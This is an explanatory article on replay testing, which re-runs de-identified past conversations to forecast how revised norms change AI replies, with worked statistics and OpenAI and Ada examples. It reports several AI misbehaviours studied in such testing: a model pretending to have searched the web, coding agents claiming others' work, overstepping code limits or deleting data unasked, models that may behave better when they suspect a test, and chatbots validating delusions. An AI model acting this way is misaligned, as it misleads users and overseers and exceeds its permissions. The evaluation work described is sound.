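# Replaying De-identified Past Conversations to Test Revised Norms for AI Behaviour

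## What is a replay test, and why use one for a revised norm?

A replay test estimates, before release, how a change to an AI system would alter its replies. The developer takes past conversations with the released system, removes details that could identify users, cuts each conversation off after a user's message, and has the changed system write the next reply. No user sees that reply. The developer uses the share of new replies that break or follow a given rule to forecast how often the changed system would do so in real use. The main evidence on the method comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who ran it at OpenAI on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They call it deployment simulation in their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

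In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot over one evening that she has not slept for three nights, that her colleagues are hiding messages to her in the office printer's test pages, and that nobody else notices. Her last message asks whether she should confront them in the morning. The released model operates under a norm, a written rule for how it should behave in some kind of situation, that requires warmth and respect for the user's own account. Its reply sympathises, agrees that the pattern is hard to put down to chance, and offers to help plan the confrontation. The developer then revises the norm to require that the model stay warm but not confirm an unfounded belief that may be a symptom of illness. A candidate model, a changed version not yet released, receives the same conversation up to and including her question. Its reply acknowledges her fear, states plainly that printer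 test pages do not carry messages to her, mentions what three nights without sleep can do, and asks whether someone could be with her tonight and whether she would talk to a doctor.

The stored conversation is the log. The prefix is the part of the log that the candidate receives, ending with her question. In a replay, the candidate continues the conversation from the prefix. One pair of replies is little evidence, so the developer repeats this with, say, 100,000 randomly chosen prefixes. A grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, labels each reply as confirming an unfounded belief or not. If 12 of the old model's replies do so and 3 of the candidate's do, the prevalence of the behaviour has fallen from 12 to 3 per 100,000 replies. Most of the prefixes will be about recipes, spreadsheets and homework, but these are useful too, because the developer can check them for new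 faults. A candidate that has started to correct a novelist about her paranoid narrator, for example, will do it somewhere in the sample.

The case is invented, but the revision is close to a real one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company had updated its norms to state more explicitly that a model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress. A later change concerned suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, which is why a replay keeps the whole prefix and not only the last message.

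### Why not release the change and watch?

Developers ordinarily test many norms by releasing them and watching what happens. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company modifies the Model Spec, its public document of norms, as it learns "from real-world deployment and feedback". Much of that document consists of defaults, such as tone and style, that users can override. If a new default makes replies too curt, people complain, the developer rolls it back, and the affected users have lost a few minutes.

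Norms on self-harm, delusions or dangerous instructions are different because a rollback doesn't help someone who has already received a bad reply and may have acted on it that night. The developer also can't take back dangerous instructions once they are sent, and the person harmed may never have used the product.

The failures are also rare, so a live trial must collect many replies before it can detect a change in their rate. In real users' conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000, and 5.2 that mirrored or reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. If the true rate under an old norm is 5 per 100,000 and a revision doubles it by mistake, a live trial that splits users between the two versions would need roughly 470,000 replies on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance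 level. (This uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions and assumes a grader that makes no errors.) By then the new version would have given about 47 harmful replies, some 23 more than under the old norm. A replay needs a sample of similar size, but no user receives the replies.

Williams and colleagues similarly argue that when candidate models can operate live software, the harms the researchers want to forecast "could occur during the evaluation itself". They were writing about leaked data and damaging changes to files, but the same reasoning applies to conversations with people in distress.

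The old norm may also harm people while its replacement is being tested. If the released model is reinforcing users' delusions now, each week of testing allows more injuries, some of them irreversible. I think this is a valid objection, but it counts more against slow testing than against replay, which doesn't require recruiting participants or waiting for rare events to happen again. *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026), a post on the tianpan.co engineering blog, recommends replaying last week's traffic because it gives a fast reading. The first live users still face some risk after replay, but they are less likely to meet something much worse than what they had.

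### The alternatives

| Method | Who meets the new behaviour | What the developer observes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | No user | One new reply to each of many past conversations, and so an estimated frequency |
| Hand-written tests | No user | Replies to situations that the test's writers thought of |
| Adversarial testing | No user, only the testers | Whether the system fails under deliberate pressure, and how |
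| A/B test | A randomly chosen share of live users | The new replies and what people do after reading them |
| Silent parallel running | No user; people see only the released system's reply | One new reply to each current message |

Hand-written tests are cheap and repeatable, but their failure rates can differ greatly from those in real use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran four published test sets on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and examined 20,000 real conversations. On a set of 30 questions about suicide, Ash gave a direct answer, the behaviour of concern in that test, 11.27% of the time. In the real conversations, clinicians confirmed three mentions of self-injury (0.015%) that drew no crisis resources, and no such case for suicide risk. Nobody could have worked out the rate in real use from the test result, though not all of the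 gap comes from unrealistic questions. The test sets ran the conversational model alone, while a separate safety classifier also covered real users, and directly answering a question is a different failure from omitting a helpline. Clinicians also reviewed only conversations that a language model had flagged, so the 0.015% is a lower bound, and four of the six authors work for Ash's maker.

Adversarial testing tries to provoke failures with hostile prompts or with cases that earlier models handled badly. It is the better tool for rare and severe harms, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replay as a complement to it. However, adversarial testing can't show how often failures occur in production traffic. For the 2025 revision, OpenAI used more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area. On those about delusions and mania, the share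 of compliant replies rose from 27% to 92%. Failures therefore fell about ninefold on the test, while OpenAI estimated a roughly threefold fall in production traffic. On emotional reliance, failures fell about seventeenfold on the test and an estimated fivefold in traffic, while for self-harm the two figures nearly agreed. In its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests are "not representative of average production traffic".

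A replay of real conversations can predict how common a behaviour will be only if the sample represents ordinary traffic, most of which is mundane. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs a form of replay in which new models continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users shared anonymously through a feedback button. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 36%. But the conversations come from older models that sometimes handled them less well, and Anthropic cautions that the test measures recovery from a bad start, not how likely Claude is to respond well from the beginning of a chat.

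Of the methods in the table, only an A/B test shows what people do next. Developers often limit exposure by starting with 1% of traffic or even 0.1%, according to tianpan.co. That helps against a gross fault that is discovered within hours. It helps less against the doubling in the earlier example, because the trial still needs 470,000 replies from the new version. With a smaller share of users, the same number of harmful replies is spread over a longer time.

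In silent parallel running, which engineers call shadow mode, the candidate answers a copy of each live message, but the user doesn't see its answer. *The silent trial* reports a medical example, a model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants. Its developers ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions. Its AUC, a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, dropped from 0.90 to 0.50. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. Testing on stored data had not revealed these problems, and replaying old conversations can mislead in the same way.

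For a chatbot, though, silent running gains less than it does in a hospital. It uses today's conversations instead of last month's, but roughly doubles the computation while it runs. The user answers the released model's reply, so the candidate never gets past a single reply, as in a replay. There is also nothing to check the candidate's reply against. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines silent deployment partly by its comparison of hidden outputs with observed outcomes or another reference standard. That works for predicting whether an infant's kidney is obstructed, because the prediction doesn't change the kidney. But what the woman with the printer pages does tomorrow may depend on which reply she read, so it isn't a reliable check on a reply she never saw.

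### What the developer can swap

A developer can put a norm into effect by training it into the model, writing it into the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), or enforcing it with a filter around the model. Anthropic, for instance, uses a small classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines. Developers can revise a filter without changing the model. OpenAI found that it had failed to block some harmful content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and began adjusting the thresholds.

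A replay can change one of these parts and hold the others still. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this approach for a tool that looks for leaked passwords and keys in code. The team reran its offline test after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model or the surrounding logic, and changed one major variable at a time so that it could tell which change had caused a result. By contrast, when OpenAI revised ChatGPT in 2025, it retrained the model but also widened access to crisis hotlines, rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It reported a 65% fall in non-compliant replies on self-harm as the improved model and additional safeguards rolled out together, so the figure does not separate their effects.

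Williams and colleagues replaced the whole model at each of several releases and kept their categories of misbehaviour fixed, so they did not isolate the effect of one revised norm. OpenAI describes the technique as general enough to simulate any property of a deployed model. That is plausible, but a developer who relies on it to test a single revised norm is going beyond the published results.

### How often, and for the better?

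A replay test estimates how often a revised norm would change an AI's behaviour. Counting changed replies can't show whether the change would be good for people, partly because no user has reacted to the new replies. Medical researchers make the same distinction. *AI as an intervention* argues that clinical AI should be judged by what happens to patients, and treats silent trials as a way to study a model's behaviour safely before an expensive randomised trial.

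A model can follow a norm more often without giving better replies, even when everyone accepts the norm's aim. Anthropic tested whether its models would change course in older conversations where Claude may have been telling users what they wanted to hear. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Haiku scored far better on this measure, but Anthropic had found in testing that the training behind Haiku's pushback could make it feel excessive to users, so it had reduced the tendency in Opus. Experts also don't always agree on which replies are good. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time.

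## How is a replay test run, step by step?

Williams and colleagues describe five steps. The first four produce a forecast before release, and the fifth checks it after release. A developer testing a single revised norm should add a replay of the old version alongside the new one.

### 1. Sample the conversations

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the released model, giving each eligible message the same chance. Some conversations aren't eligible, such as those from business accounts and those with attached files. The conversation up to and including each chosen message becomes a prefix.

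The test samples individual messages, so a conversation with forty user messages has forty chances of entering the sample, and a conversation with only one has one chance. This suits a forecast per 100,000 replies, since the long conversation also contains forty replies. It would not suit an estimate of what share of people ever receive a bad reply, because heavy users would be counted many times.

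A conversation can be cut at any point. In the conversation with the woman who had the printer pages, the draw could select her last question or an early message that mentions only bad sleep. Stopping at the early message is also a useful test, because it can reveal a different fault, such as a candidate warning about delusions when she has mentioned only bad sleep.

### 2. Generate the new replies

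The candidate then writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a setting for Codex, the company's coding agent. Each model ran in the production Codex software with its own system prompt, while another language model simulated the results of its tool calls. Williams and colleagues stop after one reply, partly because simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments.

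The developer must also decide how much of the product to include in the replay. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives rates for the model alone, without the other safety layers that act on its replies, so OpenAI expected lower rates in real use. Testing the model alone is reasonable for a norm trained into the model, but if the developer enforces the norm with a filter, a replay without the filter would show no change.

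Williams and colleagues write X → Y for the replies that model X gives to prefixes from model Y's deployment. The arrow is easy to read backwards. It runs from the model that writes the reply to the model whose conversations supplied the prefix, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. For a category of misbehaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is the share of those replies that show the misbehaviour, and r_c(X) is the share among X's real replies once it is released. The forecast is simply

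r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y).

For help with violent crime, the forecast rate, r_c(5.4 → 5.2), was 15.9 per 100,000 replies, and the realised rate, r_c(5.4), was the same. For hateful content, the forecast was 25.1 and the realised rate was 39.0.

### 3. Search for unexpected faults

Before counting anything, the developer runs an automated audit of the new replies to find kinds of misbehaviour not yet on its list. The audit comes first because graders can only count the kinds of misbehaviour someone has described to them.

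The example from OpenAI's releases is calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found that the audit would have exposed this behaviour before release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. The audit also searched only for new forms of misalignment. A developer testing a revised norm would want a wider search, because many side effects of a norm, such as needless warnings or correcting the novelist about her paranoid narrator, are faults without being deceptive or disobedient.

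Sorting the flagged replies can help as much as finding them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI grouped flagged coding replies by the user's situation and what the model did wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Some of the increases over GPT-5.4 came from GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on which code it could change, or starting to act when the user had only asked a question. A developer can work on each of these problems, but with only an overall rate it would have known just that the new model was slightly worse.

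### 4. Freeze the graders and state the forecast

The developer adds any new fault to its list, then finalizes the grader's instructions for each item. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. The grader labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so that mistakes the old model had made earlier in the prefix were not counted against the candidate.

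If the grader flags K replies out of N, Williams and colleagues estimate the failure rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), a standard adjustment called Jeffreys smoothing. When K is large, the result is nearly the same as K/N. With no failures in 100,000 replies, the forecast is about 0.5 per 100,000 instead of zero. A forecast of zero would mean the failure could never happen, and a single case after release would then be infinitely more than predicted.

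Freezing prevents the developer from adjusting the graders, perhaps without noticing, until the forecast fits the outcome. The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The April forecasts were therefore still blind to the outcome, but only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4.

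The developer can now use the forecast to decide whether to release the candidate. If the developer instead changes the candidate to fix a fault, it has to generate and grade the replies again, because the forecast was for the earlier version.

### 5. Measure again after release

Once the new model is in use, the developer applies the same frozen graders to its real replies. For GPT-5.4 the measurement ran from 7 to 21 days after release and covered about 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues then make three checks:

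- Taxonomy coverage: did a new audit of real conversations find an important kind of misbehaviour that was missing from the frozen list?
- Direction: did each known misbehaviour become more or less common, as the replay predicted?
- Closeness of rates, which they call calibration: how far was each forecast rate from the realised one?

A forecast can pass the second check and do poorly on the third. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, hateful content rose from 12.2 to 20.2 per 100,000 in the replays, while the real rate rose from 11.4 to 38.0. The forecast had the right direction but was little more than half the real rate. That may be enough for a developer that only wants to know whether a revision helps, but one that has set a maximum acceptable rate also needs the forecast to be close.

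After release, the developer can also find out where an error came from. It can replay GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations and compare the resulting rate with the real one. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the replay setting is the cause. Any difference between this replay rate and the rate from replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the change in conversations.

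These checks are impossible for a candidate that the developer abandons. If a replay wrongly forecasts a surge in harmful replies and the developer drops the revision, nobody learns that the forecast was wrong. A record of successful forecasts therefore covers only the models that the developer chose to release.

### Why replay the old model too?

If testers grade the old model's logged replies and compare them with the candidate's, a difference could come from the norm or from the setting. The logged replies come from the live product, whereas the candidate's come from a replay with altered text and possibly different tools.

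The better comparison is between X → Y and Y → Y, with both models answering the same prefixes in the same replay. If replay makes a failure look rarer than it is, it may do so by a similar factor for both models, and that factor cancels when the developer divides one rate by the other.

Harassment, meaning abusive or threatening content, is an example. GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 per 100,000, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. Compared directly, these suggest a fall of 35%. However, the simulated rate that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.2, which appears to come from replaying it on its own prefixes, was only 37.6. Compared with that, GPT-5.4's rate was almost unchanged. The real rate then rose by 13%, to 63.4, so both comparisons had the wrong sign, but the second was much nearer. A developer could use this to correct its forecast:

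r_c(X) ≈ r_c(Y) × r_c(X → Y) / r_c(Y → Y).

For harassment the formula gives about 54, closer to 63.4 than the original 36.5. (Williams and colleagues don't apply this correction in their forecasts.)

The errors don't always cancel. For disallowed sexual content, the replay overstated GPT-5.2's rate (100.3 against a real 88.7) and understated GPT-5.4's (92.1 against 110.2), so the correction would have made the forecast worse. The correction also doesn't predict direction any better. Across three releases and nine categories, comparing the two models' replayed rates gave the right direction in 20 of 27 cases. Using the old model's real rate instead also gave 20. The two methods disagree in four cases, and each is right in two of them.

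A replay can distort two models differently. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details had caused false positives in the check for fabricated facts, and that these might have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 unequally. Such differences are probably smaller when the developer changes only one norm in a model than when it replaces the whole model. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by repeating the comparison after release.

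Giving several models the same conversation prefixes can support a useful comparison even when the prefixes are old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by how often it occurred in the replays and again by how often it occurred in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

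### What pairing adds

Shared prefixes have a second advantage, which is that the developer can compare the two versions prefix by prefix. This would be useful even if the replay setting were perfect. In an invented example, a developer replays 10,000 prefixes with the old and the new version. The old version fails on 60 and the new one on 40, including 30 on which both fail. The other failures are on 30 prefixes where only the old version fails and 10 where only the new one does.

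| | New version fails | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Old version passes | 10 | 9,930 | 9,940 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, leaves out the prefixes on which both versions fail or both pass, because they don't favour either version. That leaves 40 prefixes. On 30 of them only the old version failed, and on 10 only the new one did. If the revision had made no difference, the expected split would be 20 and 20. The test statistic is

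(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10,

and a value at least this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.002.

If the developer instead treats the 60 and the 40 as results from two unrelated samples of 10,000, the difference is still 20 failures, but the probability is now about 0.05, which is borderline. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 8 to 32 fewer failures per 10,000 for the paired test, and just above 0 to 40 for the unpaired one. Matching the paired test's precision would take about 25,000 prefixes in each unrelated sample.

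The gain comes from the 30 prefixes on which both versions fail. Some conversations are hard for any version, and with separate samples one version may get more of them by chance. If the two versions had no failures in common, the statistic would be (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4, and the probability would again be about 0.05.

An ordinary A/B test can't pair replies in this way, because each live message gets a reply from only one version. *PEAR* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in testing a search engine. In the first stage, the old and new ranking methods process the same logged requests, and the developer analyses the difference on each request. The second stage uses copies of live requests, which reflect current conditions, but sends them to separate groups, so the results can't be paired.

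Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the old version would fail on a somewhat different set of prefixes if the developer ran it again. McNemar's test allows for this, since accidental changes are equally likely in both directions, but the developer can't conclude that the revision repaired any particular one of the 30. The test also assumes that the prefixes are independent. If 15 of the 30 came from one long conversation, the evidence would be much weaker than a p-value of 0.002 would normally indicate. A developer that tests 20 categories at the 5% level should also expect one false alarm on average if nothing has changed.

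OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI counted 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. If neither model was flagged more than once on the same task, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is below 0.001, however many flagged tasks the two models share. The McNemar statistic would be about 14 (39²/107) if they shared none, and 39 if Sol was also flagged on all 34 of Astra's flagged tasks.

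Even when this probability is small, the test setting may have distorted the result. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, pairing would not remove the error. OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model had shown such awareness and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This makes the explanation less likely, but a model could have suspected a test without saying so in its reasoning.

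### A second version, from customer service

In *Delta evaluation*, Gurgu and Messikh describe a replay pipeline at Ada, a company that makes AI agents for customer service. Ada's team developed it between November 2025 and April 2026 to test changes to prompts, models and settings. All the results are self-reported.

The pipeline replays recent conversations through the current version and the changed one. Most changes leave many replies the same, so software first checks whether the two versions made the same tool calls and gave the same output. A small, cheap language model then looks for replies that differ in wording but not in meaning. Only the remaining pairs go to a stronger model, the judge, which sees the full conversation, the tools and the prompts, and decides which reply is better. According to Gurgu and Messikh, a typical run covers thousands of conversations in tens of minutes,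 and trying out a change now takes hours instead of days.

*SAGE* (2026) reports a similar saving for a search system, also without independent confirmation. Replaying real queries cut the time needed to choose between candidate models from two weeks to three days. It also revealed a 16% drop in a quality score for company queries before anyone used the new version.

Ada's sample keeps the same proportions of customers, languages and conversation types as the original traffic. This protects against a sample with, say, almost no Portuguese by chance. OpenAI's uniform draw gets these proportions right on average, but in a sample of only a few thousand conversations, small groups can be over- or under-represented by chance.

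The larger difference is that OpenAI's graders label each reply on its own, which yields a failure rate, while Ada's judge chooses between two replies, which yields a win rate. A candidate could win 70% of the pairs that differ and still break a norm on self-harm more often than before, if its other replies were friendlier or better organised. For a revised safety norm, a win rate is therefore a useful addition to a failure rate but a poor replacement for it. The cheap first stage could also miss violations, because two long and sympathetic replies may differ only in half a sentence that agrees with the user's delusion. A developer could estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of the pairs marked "equivalent" to the stronger judge.

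The judge also explains each choice, and Ada's team groups the explanations into themes to see which part of a prompt needs work. In one theme, the judge had preferred an old reply that gave up over a new one that asked the customer a necessary question. The team revised the judge's instructions because they had rewarded replies that sounded confident. Gurgu and Messikh report no equivalent of OpenAI's fifth step, so their account doesn't show how often the judge's preferences matched results with real customers.

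## How does a written norm become something a replay can count?

A grader needs a yes-or-no question about a single reply, but developers rarely write norms in that form. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to state more explicitly that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The aim is clear enough, but two readers could easily disagree about whether "I'm always here if you want to talk" breaks the norm.

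OpenAI bridges the gap with detailed guides that it calls taxonomies. They explain how to recognise a sensitive conversation and describe good and bad replies. The company also announced in October 2025 that emotional reliance and mental health emergencies would join its standard tests for new models. Both areas appear among the categories that Williams and colleagues counted in their replays:

| Norm | Category | What the grader counts |
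|---|---|---|
| Support and respect users' real-world relationships | Emotional Reliance | Replies that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity, or that manipulate the user |
| Avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress | Mental Health | Replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs |

An invented instruction for Emotional Reliance might read: "Label only the assistant's last reply. Answer yes if it encourages the user to prefer the assistant to other people, claims that nobody else understands them, or uses guilt to keep them talking. Answer no if it only expresses warmth or offers to talk again." Under this instruction, "I'm always here if you want to talk" gets a no, and "You don't need them, you have me" gets a yes.

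The Mental Health category counts only harmful agreement, although the October 2025 revision also asked for empathy towards people who show signs of delusion. If the candidate told the woman with the printer pages only "That's false, see a doctor", the reply would pass. This narrow scope is defensible for a category meant to catch serious harm, but a developer who wants to know whether the model follows the whole norm also needs one grader for coldness and another for overcorrection, such as warning the novelist about her narrator.

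The threshold for counting a failure also changes the rate. For its October 2025 figures, OpenAI counted every reply that did not *fully* comply with its taxonomies, which is a stricter standard than counting only replies that reinforce a delusion. Rates based on these two standards can't be compared, even though they concern the same norms.

Splitting a broad norm into several narrow questions can make labels more consistent. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, examined the transcript of a ChatGPT user named Brooks. Adler concluded that more than four in five of the chatbot's replies deserved a flag for excessive validation, constant agreement or telling Brooks how special he was. According to Adler, these are OpenAI's own metrics for behaviour that worsens delusions. The case shows that narrow questions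 can pick out a conversation that went badly, but not how common such conversations are, because Adler didn't choose this one at random.

### When the yardstick moves with the norm

Suppose a developer revises a norm, rewrites the grader to match, and finds that the new model version fails less often than the old one. The new version may behave better, or the new grader may count fewer things as failures. Freezing the grader before release doesn't tell us which if the old version's failure rate still comes from the old grader.

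A developer can grade replies from both versions of the model under both the old and revised norms. In an invented example, the old norm requires the model to refuse any question about toxic gases from household chemicals. The revised norm permits safety information, such as which cleaners not to mix, but no quantities or instructions. The developer has both versions answer the same 100,000 conversation prefixes and grades each reply once under each norm. The table gives the number of failures.

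| | Graded under the old norm | Graded under the revised norm |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's replies | 60 | 20 |
| New version's replies | 90 | 15 |

Suppose the old version fails on 60 prefixes under the old norm, but the revised norm permits 40 of those replies, leaving 20 failures. The new version fails on 15 under the revised norm. The fair comparison is 20 against 15, because both counts use the same norm. Grading each version only under its own norm would show a fall from 60 to 15, or 75%, but 40 of the 45 fewer failures would come from the change in norm. Even the difference between 20 and 15 could be chance. In the case most favourable to the new version, its 15 failures are all on prefixes where the old version also failed, which leaves five on which only the old version failed. The exact form of McNemar's test, which suits small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for this result.

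Failures under the old norm rose from 60 to 90. The developer should expect a rise because it trained the new version to answer questions that the old norm told it to refuse. Someone should still read the 75 replies that break only the old norm and check that they contain the kind of safety advice the revision was meant to allow.

A change of grader can also make old and new rates hard to compare, even when the norm stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared several models on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test set of production prompts that earlier models had answered badly. They used recomputed rates for GPT-5 because the graders had changed since its system card was published. OpenAI had also warned in October 2025 that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones, because its taxonomies and tools were still developing. A developer can regrade an old model only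 if it kept the model's replies or can still run the model.

### Two revisions at OpenAI

The household chemicals example resembles a change OpenAI made in August 2025, when it moved from refusals towards what it calls safe completions. OpenAI says this training method teaches a model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, for instance by giving a partial or general answer without unsafe detail. A grader that only checks whether the model refused is of little use here, because a reply can now be correct without refusing, and a refusal that withholds harmless help can be a failure. The grader has to check separately whether the reply contains unsafe detail and whether the model could safely have offered more.

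OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it trained partly with safe completions, reduced non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. This is weak evidence about the method because the two models differ in many other ways, and a figure for mental health emergencies doesn't show how GPT-5 handles a question about chemistry.

OpenAI published more detailed figures for its October 2025 work on sensitive conversations. Besides running automated tests on hard conversations, it estimated changes in production traffic and had psychiatrists and psychologists compare replies from different models.

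| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies in production traffic, against the GPT-5 of August 15 | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | Replies reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 507 |

The clinicians' smaller figures are compatible with the others, because they come from difficult conversations and a different baseline. They are also more independent, because OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance. The model could therefore have learned to satisfy the taxonomies without improving as much by other standards. But the clinicians were not fully independent, since some members of the same group wrote ideal replies for OpenAI.

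OpenAI judged the old and new versions by its current taxonomies (the right-hand column of the two-by-two table) and gave no figures under the earlier norms. The omission matters less than it would for safe completions, because OpenAI described the Model Spec changes as making longstanding goals more explicit, not reversing them.

The company also estimated how often the norms apply. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.03%. A random sample of 100,000 messages would therefore include about 10 messages with the first kind of sign, 50 with the second and 30 with the third, so very few prefixes would test the revision's main purpose.

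The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on the difficult cases, which limits how accurate any grader can appear. When two clinicians give opposite labels, the grader can match only one of them, so even a grader that matched both whenever they agreed would match each clinician only about 86% to 89% of the time on average.

Some of the agreement is also luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

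κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each clinician called half the replies undesirable, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would lie between 0.42 and 0.54. If each called only a fifth undesirable, p_e would be 0.68, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". Agreement is probably much higher in ordinary traffic, where most replies are plainly harmless, but a norm about delusions has to work on the difficult cases.

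### The Model Spec update of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its norms around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the change. The update appears to have come without a replay or any other published test of the new norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the document, and that the company is exploring new training methods and will share results later. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says OpenAI gave no date for those results. Neither account mentions a measurement of how the revision would change replies.

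An earlier update, announced in February 2025 in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, did come with a test. OpenAI began collecting challenging prompts to measure how well its models followed each principle. A model generated prompts and experts reviewed them, so the results did not show how often the models followed the principles in real use.

Some of the 2026 revisions would also change what counts as a violation. OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, so a developer counting every violation of the document would find far fewer style violations from October 29, even if the models' replies stayed the same.

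In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the old and new versions and points out that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which the user can explicitly override. Deleting a file while tidying a folder could then be a violation in one conversation and acceptable in another, so the grader has to check the prefix for the user's permission before labelling the reply.

A model can break a norm about context in opposite ways. In one of the document's examples, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and an old order confirmation in the model's context mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without mentioning it is bad, but so is adding the note without asking, because the user never told the model about the allergy. A yes-or-no label would count both mistakes as failures, but a developer would want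 to count them separately, since correcting one could easily cause more of the other.

thezvi's main objection is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they give no guidance in difficult cases. If this is right, it is a problem for graders as well, because examples that everyone would label the same way don't show where the line is. A developer could write pairs of borderline replies, have people label them, and add them to the grader's instructions before freezing them.

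### When the grader is wrong

Even a very accurate grader can greatly overestimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all five but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless replies. Those errors add about 100 flags, so the measured rate is about 105 per 100,000, or 21 times the true rate, and fewer than one in twenty flags are correct.

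If the revision doubled the true rate to 10, the reported rate would rise from 105 to 110, an increase of only 5%. An unpaired comparison would need about 470,000 replies from each version with a perfect grader, but about 6.7 million with this grader.

In principle, the developer can correct the reported rate. If p is the true rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the reported rate m is

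m = s × p + f × (1 − p),

and therefore

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

But the correction requires a very precise value for f. If the real value is 0.095% and the developer assumes 0.1%, the reported rate is about 100 per 100,000 and the corrected estimate is zero. To estimate f with a standard error of 1 per 100,000, the developer would need about ten million harmless replies with reliable labels.

Having people check only the 105 flags takes much less work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader caught only half of the real failures, the checked rate would be 2.5 per 100,000, and people couldn't tell from the flagged replies that this was too low. Setting the grader to flag more readily would catch more failures but also produce more false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in its own measurements and compares it to testing for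 a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

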